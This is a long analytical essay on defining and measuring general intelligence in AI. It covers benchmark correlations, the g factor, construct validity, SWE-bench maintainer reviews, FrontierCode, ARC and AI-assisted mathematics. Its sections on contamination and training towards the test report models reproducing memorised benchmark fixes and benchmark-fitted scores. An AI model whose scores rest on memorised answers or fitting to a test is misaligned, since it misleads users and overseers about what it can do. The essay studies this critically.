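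Bennett then defines AGI as an "artificial scientist", a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. It would have to plan and carry out useful experiments, learn about cause and effect, and balance gathering knowledge with using it. Like OpenAI's definition, this one sets a standard of achievement and so cannot explain why a system meets it. But science has an advantage over a fixed benchmark as evidence, because developers cannot train a system on answers nobody has found yet.

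Researchers could start from a fact that needs explaining instead of choosing a standard. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, largely by instinct. Humans have no instinct for building either, but can design both, and have learned to do algebra, run hospitals and fly to the Moon. Chimpanzees, whose brains are about a third the size of ours, have done nothing comparable. "General intelligence" could be a name for whatever it is about human brains that explains this difference.

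We can describe this range of achievement without mentioning tests or intelligence, so the definition is not circular. At first it explains no more than Molière's dormitive principle, since it names a cause without saying what it is. But a name for an unknown cause can be useful if people go on to look for the cause, just as chemists investigated water before they knew what it was made of. They might find that there isn't one. Perhaps humans stand out mostly because we have language and can build on what earlier generations learned, or perhaps many small advantages add up. "General intelligence" would then be a name for a collection of things, or a misleading name for something else.

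The result also depends on which achievement we choose to explain. Legg and Hutter note that if we judged success by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Choosing the range of things that humans have learned to do avoids that result, but makes the definition harder to apply to AI. If general intelligence is the particular mechanism in human brains, a machine that learned just as wide a range of things in a different way would not have it. If it is any ability that produces such a range, the machine would have it, even if it did each thing less well than a person.

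## Do correlations between benchmarks reveal one ability behind the scores?

Whether "general intelligence" names one ability or a collection of separate ones looks like something researchers could find out. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on the others, and he proposed that a single general intelligence lay behind them all. Psychologists call the pattern the positive manifold: scores on different mental tests all correlate positively with one another. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they show no such tendency.)

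The positive manifold seems to answer Popper's objection, because the definition of a vocabulary test doesn't guarantee that it will predict scores in mental arithmetic. Suppose the researcher who defined intelligence as the score on her old benchmark claims that models that do better on it will also do better on new ones. This claim could be false, and it was false for models A and B. If it holds for hundreds of models and many benchmarks, she has discovered something that didn't follow from her definition. One ability behind all the scores would explain this, but so would several other things.

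### Stronger correlations than in people

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) analysed the scores of 591 language models from a public leaderboard on 12 tests of mathematics, common sense, reading and specialist knowledge. All the correlations between tests were positive, a pattern called a positive manifold, and they averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. The general factor, or g, is the single statistical dimension that summarises this pattern. It accounted for about 66% of the variation in the models' scores, compared with usually 40% to 50% in people.

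Some of this difference comes from the tests. Half of them had more than 300 questions, far more than a person could answer without getting tired, so luck had less effect on the scores. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also more alike than those psychologists give to people, and none of them measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed.

Gignac had argued elsewhere that intelligence requires success at *novel* tasks, and that language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, may be showing achievement instead. This is close to Chollet's distinction between intelligence and skill. Ilić and Gignac therefore called what they had found "artificial general ability" and left open whether it was intelligence or "merely artificial general achievement". Correlations cannot settle the question, because either could produce the same pattern.

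### One number from many scores

Researchers often summarise correlations by computing the first principal component, which is a weighted total of the scores. They rescale each test so that its scores have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, then find the weights that make the test-takers' totals vary as much as possible. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise bigger weights alone would increase the variance.

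For two tests with a correlation of 0.5, the best weights are about 0.71 each, and the totals have a variance of 1.5. The two tests have a combined variance of 2, so the first component accounts for 75% of it. More generally, if there are K tests and every pair has the same positive correlation r, the first component's share is:

(1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K

| Correlation between tests | 2 tests | 5 tests | 12 tests |
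|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 60% | 54% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 84% | 82% |

The first component's share of the variance depends on the number of benchmarks as well as on how strongly they correlate, so using only a few benchmarks inflates it.

David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute used this method in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. He collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but more than half of the possible scores were missing. Only 19 models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance in those models' scores on the five benchmarks. It would account for 60% in five human tests with a typical correlation of 0.5, so the models' scores were more closely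 related, even allowing for the small number of tests.

Krakauer then grouped the models by release date and repeated the analysis on four benchmarks:

| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

He attributes the fall to developers adopting different approaches. At the peak, they were all training larger models on more data. Later, some specialised in programming, and others trained models to reason at length before answering.

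The 64% is very weak evidence for this, because it comes from four models. With so few models, even four unrelated benchmarks would typically give a first component of around 60% by chance. Krakauer acknowledges that the group is too small for a statistical test. The fall from 92% to 80% rests on more models, but still only fifteen, and it may have happened just because the models' scores became more alike as they approached full marks on the older benchmarks. Correlations shrink when test-takers differ less. For example, height is a fair guide to weight among adults in general, but not among adults who are all within an inch of six feet.

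Larger samples confirm the general factor, but not its decline. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. They took this partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

### What else could make the scores rise together?

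Many of the models on public leaderboards are slightly altered copies of others. If a leaderboard had 300 copies of one model and 300 of another, and the first was better at both mathematics and law, the correlation between the two subjects would be perfect, but it would rest on only two models. Ilić and Gignac dealt with this by discarding 85% of their 3,862 models, and got similar results from larger and smaller selections. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, kept more than 4,000 models and adjusted for who had submitted them. They analysed answers to individual questions from six benchmarks and still found a strong general factor, so copying does not seem to explain the factor.

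Another possibility is that newer models are better at everything. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Krakauer allowed for this by predicting each model's scores from its release date and correlating the differences between predicted and actual scores. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations stayed positive. Progress over time therefore explains part of the pattern, and perhaps more than these figures suggest. Release date is only a rough guide to the resources behind a model, because companies often release small, cheap models alongside large, expensive ones.

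Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, suspects that the general factor mostly reflects size. A language model's size is its number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Across 4,395 models and 19 kinds of puzzle, the average correlation was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 once Kearns allowed for size, so size left most of the correlation unexplained. Kearns also reports that the dominant factor split into two of similar strength in a statistical model that included size. But that model also replaced a straight-line relationship between ability and score with an S-shaped curve. When Kearns used the curve without size, the factor split in much the same way, so the curve seems to be responsible.

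Size might be part of general ability rather than a rival explanation for the scores. Engineers can count a model's parameters before testing it, much as the naturalist could measure her moths' wings before counting survivors, so an explanation based on size would have grounds independent of the scores. It still wouldn't show that there is only one ability, because extra parameters might improve one thing that every task uses or hundreds of separate things at once.

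Differences in training data could also make benchmark scores correlate. Krakauer points out that language models learn from much the same internet text. What they share cannot explain why some score higher than others, but they also differ in how much text they learn from. A larger sample of the internet contains more law, medicine and mathematics, so a model trained on it could do better in all three without any single ability connecting them.

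The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson had a more radical explanation, which he published in 1916 and which psychologists call sampling theory. Suppose that there are 100 independent skills, so that being good at one tells you nothing about the rest, and that each test draws on 50 of them at random. Any two tests will have 25 skills in common on average. If a test score is the sum of the skills it draws on, and all the skills vary equally, the correlation between two tests is the number they share divided by the number each one uses:

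25 ÷ 50 = 0.5

This is close to the correlation that psychologists find in people, and its only cause is overlap between the tests. If each test drew on 73 skills instead, two tests would share about 53 and correlate at 0.73, the average for Ilić and Gignac's models. Overlap on that scale is plausible, because nearly every benchmark for language models requires reading the question, following instructions and giving an answer in the right format, and many also require some arithmetic or general knowledge.

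It might take an experiment to tell Thomson's theory from Spearman's, such as training a model on one skill and seeing which of its other scores change. Hardy and colleagues have suggestive evidence from existing models. After they separated out the general factor, models trained to follow instructions did much better on a benchmark of instruction following but worse on one of what they call "soft reasoning". These abilities seem able to change separately, but the models weren't randomly assigned to different kinds of training, so other differences between them might be responsible.

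### A component that has to exist

Every set of scores that vary has a first principal component, which is the weighted total with the largest variance possible under a fixed limit on the weights. Heene (2008), in *A Rejoinder to Mackintosh and some Remarks on the Concept of General Intelligence*, argues that psychologists who equate g with this component have therefore discovered nothing by finding it. Even if two tests had a correlation of −0.5, so that people who did well on one tended to do badly on the other, the first component would still account for 75% of the variance, though one of its weights would be negative.

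Heene contrasts this with Spearman's original hypothesis that performance on every test depends on one shared trait, g, and a factor specific to that test. Evidence could show this hypothesis to be false, because it implies that tests should be uncorrelated among people with the same level of g. It also implies that the correlation between two tests is the product of their correlations with g. If four tests correlate with g at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the first two should correlate with each other at 0.72 and the last two at 0.42. The product of those two correlations is about 0.30. Pairing the first test with the third and the second with the fourth gives correlations of 0.63 and 0.48, whose product is also about 0.30. The products should match for any four tests, however we pair them. According to Heene, they did not match in larger sets of human tests, and by 1932 Spearman himself had accepted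 that he needed more factors, such as mechanical and arithmetical ability. Heene concludes that g as a single trait is "well defined and false".

Language models' scores fail this check too. In Ilić and Gignac's data, two tests of common sense and sentence understanding correlate at 0.95 and two mathematics tests at 0.80, and the product is 0.76. Pairing each language test with a different mathematics test gives correlations of 0.58 and 0.73, and their product is 0.42. If a single ability explained all the correlations, the two products would be about equal. Ilić and Gignac also found that a one-factor model fitted the data badly. They added a smaller factor for reading and knowledge and allowed three pairs of tests to correlate for reasons other than the factors. They made these changes after seeing the data, so the improved fit is not an independent test of their model.

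Heene is right about Spearman's hypothesis, but the charge of tautology applies more narrowly than it may seem. A first component must exist, but nothing guarantees that it will account for 90% of the variance in five benchmarks rather than 20%, or that all its weights will be positive. Its size and the signs of its weights depend on the correlations, which could have been different. Someone who reports a large first component with positive weights has redescribed the positive manifold and has not yet found anything behind it.

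Another of Krakauer's results follows largely from arithmetic. After removing the first component from his five benchmarks, he found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He concluded that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. But the benchmarks had nearly equal weights in that component, so removing it was much like subtracting each model's average from its scores. Differences from an average always add up to zero, so a model that is above its own average on some benchmarks must be below it on others. With five equally variable benchmarks, this alone produces an average correlation of −0.25. It does not determine which pairs stay positive, however, so the positive correlations, such as those between competition mathematics and advanced science and between school mathematics and programming, may reflect real similarities between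 those tasks.

### How defenders of g reply

Most defenders of g no longer claim that it explains every correlation. John Carroll's hierarchy, part of Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, puts g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge in the middle, and narrow skills at the bottom. Heene's refutation of a single trait does not refute a general ability that is one influence among several. This version can also be tested. Kearns explains that a factor model, unlike a principal component, allows each test to have its own errors and makes predictions about the correlations that the data may contradict.

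Defenders also answer that g does not depend on one choice of tests. Krakauer cites research in which g-factors from independently constructed sets of human tests correlated at more than 0.95. Heene objects to a weaker form of this argument, based on similar *weights*, because two sets of tests could have identical weights even if no score in one set was related to any score in the other. That is true, but it doesn't answer evidence that the factors themselves are correlated.

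Thomson's theory can explain why different sets of tests agree. Suppose two sets of 20 tests each draw on the 100 independent skills, with every test using a random 50. The total scores on the two sets will correlate at about 0.95, because the tests in each set together cover nearly all the skills. Agreement between sets of tests therefore shows that g doesn't depend on a particular set, but not that it is a single cause. The same applies to the correlation of 0.86 that Haznitrama and colleagues found between ten models' results on the researchers' own tests and the models' average on standard benchmarks.

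Other evidence for g includes its links with education, work and health, and reports of similar general factors in dogs, orangutans and mice. The animal studies suggest that the pattern does not come only from schooling or familiarity with exams. But overlapping skills could still explain it, since animals may have them too, and people who treat g as a mere index can accept all of these findings.

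Even if a single ability caused the correlations, they would not show that any particular AI system had general intelligence in the sense of doing well across many kinds of task. Correlations describe how test-takers differ, not how much they can do. If three models scored 2%, 4% and 6% on every benchmark, the correlations would be perfect, though none could do much. If every model scored 95% on everything, there would be no correlations, because the scores would not differ. Ilić and Gignac accept something like the first result. They discuss a proposal to use "artificial general intelligence" for the positive manifold itself, which weak systems can show too. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which also applies factor analysis to language models, describes the analogy with human test-takers as "mathematical (rather than cognitive)".

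### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that minds can't all be placed on one line from simple programs through people to superintelligent machines, though a general factor may suggest such a ranking. Like Legg and Hutter, they understand general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, but they deny that anyone can weight these goals and environments without being arbitrary. If one formula gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, an equally plausible formula will give it a very different number.

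They expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability at some tasks with failures that few people would make. If so, a blunder on an easy question does not prove that a system lacks general intelligence. A high IQ score does not prove that it has any either because, as Chen also pointed out, high scores may not go with the same abilities in machines as they do in people.

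Haznitrama and colleagues found some of this strangeness when they gave ten models, mostly from 2025, tests that psychologists use on people. In one test, the test-taker completes patterns. People averaged 81% when the patterns were pictures (in an earlier study) and about 44% when they were made of letters and symbols, whereas the models generally did better with text. In another test, the test-taker searches boxes for hidden tokens while avoiding boxes that are no longer worth opening. People found it hard to remember their moves, but scored 98% when they could see a record of them. Several models scored close to zero on the harder picture version even though they had the full record. Only two of the ten models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, tended to score lower on the same versions of the tests that people found difficult. The human groups had only nine or eleven members, but the differences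 were large.

In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) go further than Chilson and Schwitzgebel by arguing that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its surroundings, including its tools and companions. They say that comparing agents from different settings is "at best challenging and at worst incoherent". The surroundings do matter, since a model with a calculator can do things that it cannot do alone. But some comparisons, like Bennett's, need no choice of weights, because one model does better than the other on every task in the same conditions. The positive manifold makes such cases more common among language models, because a model that is better at one task is usually better at others.

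Correlations between benchmarks are less useful for comparing a model with a person, because the two have different combinations of strengths, so their ranking depends on how much weight each task gets.

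## Do benchmark scores predict success outside the benchmarks?

Correlations between benchmarks compare scores only with other scores, but people who use an AI model want to know how well it will do work that isn't a test. Employers have the same problem with job applicants. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) points out that an employer doesn't care whether a worker can arrange blocks, but may still use a block test if it forecasts something the employer does care about. A test's predictive validity is the degree to which its scores forecast an outcome outside the test.

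### A network of predictions

Predictive validity requires an outcome to check the score against, but psychologists often want to measure traits that no single outcome can establish, such as proneness to anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed a psychology exam. If a psychologist says the test measures anxiety, a critic could reply that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students also dread failing.

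More findings can help decide between them. The scores also correlate with how tense the students seem to their friends (0.45) and with how badly electric shocks disrupt their thinking (0.55). They barely correlate with the students' career aims, which would be odd if the test measured ambition. Cronbach and Meehl call a set of links like this a "nomological network", and argue that a construct gets its meaning from its place in one. At least some of the links must involve observable things, and the tester must state the links clearly enough for others to check.

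Explaining a score by a construct is not empty, because the construct has implications beyond the score. "She scored high because she is anxious" implies that her friends will find her tense and that shocks will disrupt her thinking, and either could turn out to be false. An explanation that only restates the score, such as "she scored high because she is a high scorer", has no such implications.

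The researcher who redefined intelligence as an average after model B beat model A could also avoid circularity. Cronbach and Meehl would let her change her definition, but they insist that a new interpretation needs "a fresh body of data". She might predict that B, which has the higher average, will make fewer mistakes than A when checking contracts. If such predictions kept failing, she would have to stop claiming that her average measures intelligence.

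Even if benchmark scores predicted success elsewhere, that would not prove that the benchmarks measure general intelligence. In another of Cronbach and Meehl's examples, a tester finds that scores for vocabulary, arithmetic and general knowledge rise and fall together, and concludes that intelligence is skill with words. She correctly predicts that low scorers will also express themselves badly and misread complicated directions. But scores on a test in which people arrange blocks, following instructions given in mime, also correlate strongly with the others. Her account of what she was measuring was too narrow, even though her predictions had succeeded. Cronbach and Meehl conclude that a construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct'".

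Some predictions don't require a construct such as anxiety. A tester could predict sweaty palms directly from scores on an anxiety test. But counsellors often have to make predictions about situations with no track record, and then they rely on what psychologists know about anxiety in general. The concept of intelligence would be similarly useful if it helped people predict how an AI model will do in a new kind of job.

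Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Tests designed for people may also be invalid for machines. In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, Burden (2024) imagines giving a good human intelligence test to a dog, which would score zero, partly because it can't read. Burden also warns that a test that works in the laboratory may not predict what happens in use.

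### What benchmark designers report

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) investigated how often AI researchers provide evidence of validity. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conference series between 2018 and 2024, and narrowed them down to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts then answered a standard set of questions about the benchmarks.

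About 53% of the papers offered such evidence, but this was sometimes little more than the designers' opinion that their tasks reflected what users want. Only 31% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. 16% of the papers used statistical tests or margins of error to compare models, so readers of the rest could not easily tell a real difference from luck.

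Bean and colleagues give an example of how choosing tasks for convenience can mislead. Some benchmark designers take questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. The questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle harder arithmetic.

These percentages are approximate because experts who reviewed the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also left out benchmarks that companies publish outside conferences, including some of the most widely used.

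### Puzzles and popularity

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) compares models' scores on two versions of Chollet's ARC puzzles with their ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote for the answer they prefer from two unnamed models. Models that did better on ARC were not always rated higher on LMArena. The paper calls the correlation "limited", without giving a figure, and concludes that intelligence benchmarks fail to predict what people care about.

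That conclusion is too strong, because votes are a questionable measure of what people care about. A voter may prefer a confident, well-presented answer to a correct one. Kearns also cites research showing that AI companies distorted the rankings on Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then called, by reporting their results selectively. Most conversations don't require working out an unfamiliar rule from three examples, so a model could be very good at that without being popular. The comparison does show that ARC scores aren't a reliable guide to popularity, but Chollet proposed ARC as a test of how efficiently systems learn.

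Dhar and colleagues propose measuring "generality" instead of intelligence. They define it as a model's average performance over all the tasks in its environment, weighted by how likely each task is to come up. They calculate that testing a model on n tasks reduces the error in this estimate by a factor of about √n, so 100 tasks would give an estimate about ten times as precise as one task would. But the calculation assumes that evaluators pick the tasks at random from the environment, so measuring generality involves the same sampling problem as measuring intelligence.

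### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Software is a better place to check scores against real work, because programmers already judge one another's changes. In an open-source project, anyone may read the code and propose a change, and the maintainers decide whether to merge it into the official version. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024, contains 500 problems that users had reported in 12 such projects. A model is given the problem and the old code, and writes a fix. It succeeds if the new code passes automated tests that the model wasn't given.

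*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports how maintainers judged such fixes. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change.) METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 fixes by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Most of these fixes had passed the automated tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 fixes that people had written and the projects had merged. They did not know which fixes were written by people.

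The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, perhaps because judgements of quality are subjective. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% would get 50%. The models' adjusted acceptance rates were still, on average, 24 percentage points lower than their benchmark scores. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests, because they were badly written, broke other parts of the program, or did not solve the problem.

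Higher benchmark scores did not always mean more usable work, although a benchmark can exaggerate how useful models are and still show which ones are better. On the problems that METR used, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests 51 times and its successor, Claude 4 Opus, passed 60 times. But the maintainers would have merged hardly any more of the newer model's fixes, because many of the additional fixes that passed were poorly written.

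METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't do better. Each model had only one attempt, whereas people usually revise their code after a maintainer comments on it, and clearer instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. Newer models may also do better.

METR also cites its field trial from early 2025, in which open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. The best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. Anyone who predicted from these scores that AI would save the developers time would have been wrong. But the trial measured how well people worked with AI, which also depends on how they use it, and its models are now nearly two years old.

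### Training towards the test

Developers can weaken the link between a score and real work by trying to raise the score. Cronbach and Meehl discuss the same problem with coaching pupils for a test. The test can still be a good measure of how well pupils think if the coaching also improves their schoolwork, but it is a poor measure if the coaching improves only their test results. Similarly, training a model on thousands of varied programming problems may make it better at both SWE-bench Verified and ordinary programming, while training it on the benchmark's own solutions may raise only the score.

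In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently. They found serious flaws in 59% of the problems. Some tests required a particular function name that wasn't in the problem description, and others checked for features that the description didn't include.

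That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every problem except these would score about 84%, so gains beyond that could partly reflect luck or memorized answers.

OpenAI found signs that models had memorized parts of the benchmark. Its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the problem didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included details about this setting from a later version of the software. OpenAI then used another model to test what GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce from the benchmark. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem's wording. Gemini did so when given only a problem's identifier.

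This is strong evidence of contamination, but it doesn't show how much contamination raised the scores. OpenAI reports that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, but doesn't estimate the overall effect. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark itself, labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI's audit also raises a question about METR's assumption that maintainers would reject any fix that failed the automated tests. If the tests often reject good fixes, METR underestimated the models. METR had checked this on 27 problems and found only one good fix that the tests had rejected, and correcting for it made little difference. The two findings are compatible because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model had often failed, and bad tests are likely to be common among those.

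Scores can mislead even if no model has seen the questions. Bean and colleagues warn that when developers keep using one benchmark to choose between methods, they end up with methods suited to that benchmark. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of a model, each able to solve 70% of all problems of some kind, and tests them on the same 100 problems. If the versions' errors are independent, the best version will typically score about 78%. The developer releases that version and advertises its score, but it will solve only about 70% of new problems of the same kind.

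New tests can reveal such differences. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) presents a programming model by a company that makes AI coding tools, and compares it with its rivals on two versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests how well models carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-2 | 92.8% | 27.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 91.4% | 55.8% |
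| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9% | 57.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 88.4% | 20.3% |

The four models score within five points of one another on the older version but up to 38 points apart on the newer one, where SWE-2 drops from first to third. This could be because the older version was close to saturation, because developers had trained their models for it, or because the newer version tests different skills. A buyer could not have predicted these gaps from the older scores.

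### FrontierCode

Cognition also created a benchmark that is closer to the maintainers' decision about whether to merge a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped to write 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each. For each task, a maintainer listed the faults that would stop her from merging a change. A change with any of these faults scores zero, and otherwise its score depends on how many of the other criteria it meets. Automated tests check what the code does, and language models judge qualities such as style. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination.

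One task was to write a single function through which a program would send all its warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the remaining lines. Users would see the same message either way, so a test of what they see would not have detected the problem. But if another programmer later changed the new function to send warnings somewhere else, only the first line would go there. The maintainer counted this as a reason not to merge the change.

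Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) followed in October, with stricter criteria and larger tasks from more projects. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on the previous version and 45.5% on the new one. Cognition's own SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%, which took it from third place to last among the six models compared. Cognition may have fitted SWE-2 too closely to the old version, or SWE-2 may be worse at large tasks. Either way, Cognition does not seem to have designed the new version to favor its own model.

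A high score on FrontierCode is still a forecast that maintainers would merge a model's changes, because they write the criteria in advance and do not review every change the model produces. Lu and colleagues say that the maintainers would approve any change that met the criteria. Other researchers could test this claim as METR did, by showing maintainers the changes without saying who wrote them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels the previous version "Not enough info". No score could predict merging perfectly, since METR's maintainers turned down about a third of the human fixes that their own projects had accepted.

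### Answers that nobody had

AI systems have also solved problems for which no examiner had the answer. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

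In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error.

These results avoid many of the problems with benchmarks. Claude could learn from mathematicians' earlier work on the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody could have trained it on a proof, because none existed. Mathematicians had wanted a proof for more than a century, so the problem wasn't chosen because Claude could solve it, and the result, unlike a score, matters in itself. The proof is also correct however we define intelligence, so even someone who rejects every benchmark should accept that Claude helped to produce it.

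It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to Claude. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is therefore stronger evidence of what Claude could do with an expert than of what it could do alone. A single famous success also doesn't show how often such attempts fail.

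OpenAI's manuscripts are more informative on both points. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model received about 4,000 problems, usually with one prompt each, so it did most of the work without human guidance. It made progress on about 9% of them. That is a remarkable amount of new mathematics, but the model would probably fail on another problem of the same kind.

Benchmark scores may have predicted some success outside the benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics problems, and that it had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. We would expect this if FrontierMath measures the ability to do mathematical research. But one model is not enough to establish a correlation. Researchers could give the same open problems to models with a wide range of FrontierMath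 scores and see whether those with higher scores solve more of them.

Even a strong correlation would be evidence only about mathematics, which is unusually well suited to AI. A computer can check a proof written in Lean, so a system can make thousands of attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. No program can check as reliably whether a lesson helped a pupil or whether a contract protects a client. A system that got better at mathematics in this way might not have improved as much at teaching or law.

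GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8% on FrontierCode 2.0, and it failed the maintainers' criteria far more often than it failed the hardest FrontierMath problems. Percentages on different tests aren't directly comparable, though, and many human programmers might score lower on FrontierCode.

If a person proved the Riemann hypothesis, we would reasonably expect her to be able to learn to check contracts, but we cannot assume the same of a machine. Claude writes software and answers questions on many subjects, so its abilities are far broader than a chess program's. We know this from watching it do those things, and we would know it whether or not it had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

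## What happens when a system passes a test of general intelligence?

Researchers keep proposing tests that only a generally intelligent system should be able to pass. When a system passes one, they can call the system generally intelligent, but then they are treating the test as the definition, and they have no answer to a critic who finds an easy task that the system fails. Or they can reject the result and write a harder test. But they can do the same each time a system passes, so "AI is not yet generally intelligent" may become a claim that nothing could refute.

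Popper discussed this kind of evasion in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. Someone who believes that all swans are white can meet a black swan, decide that whiteness is part of what "swan" means, and conclude that the bird is not a swan. Popper allowed scientists to change their definitions, but he counted the result as a new theory, which they must test afresh. Cronbach and Meehl demanded new data whenever a tester reinterprets her scores, for a similar reason.

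It seems legitimate to replace a test that a system has passed if the test's designers named its flaw beforehand or can demonstrate the flaw without using the pass as evidence. For example, if a program that blindly tries every combination of rules also does well, the test is too easy to cheat. The fact that a machine passed is not enough to show that the test didn't require intelligence.

### Three versions of one test

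Chollet's ARC puzzles are a good case to judge by this standard, because their designers have replaced them twice. On the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. That December, the company's o3 scored 75.7% on a set that developers could not see, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), from ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, called this a breakthrough but denied that o3 was AGI, since it still failed some very easy tasks.

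ARC Prize had said all year that passing would not amount to AGI, and it had been working on a second version since 2022, so it was not inventing an excuse. There was also independent evidence that the puzzles were too easy to solve without general intelligence. In 2020, a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations solved about 20% of them, and by the end of 2024 a collection of competition entries that used little compute could together solve 81%.

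ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the coloured grids but required several steps of reasoning, so a typical puzzle took people about five minutes instead of thirty seconds. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24% (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). By the following summer, several leading models had passed 90%, according to the table in ARC Prize's *Results*.

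The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that models had, in effect, been able to practise for the first two versions of the test. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers with a program, and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, the private ones contain little that is new to the model. The evidence comes from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Gemini received the grids as numbers, with instructions that did not mention ARC or say which number stood for which colour, yet it correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta. This is good evidence, independent of the score, that Gemini had seen the format before, but it does not show how much that familiarity raised the score.

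The third version, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games on a grid. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score for each level compares the number of actions the player needs with the number needed by people seeing the game for the first time. The ratio is squared, so a model that needs 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 gets (10/100)² = 1% for that level. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported overall results at launch of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI.

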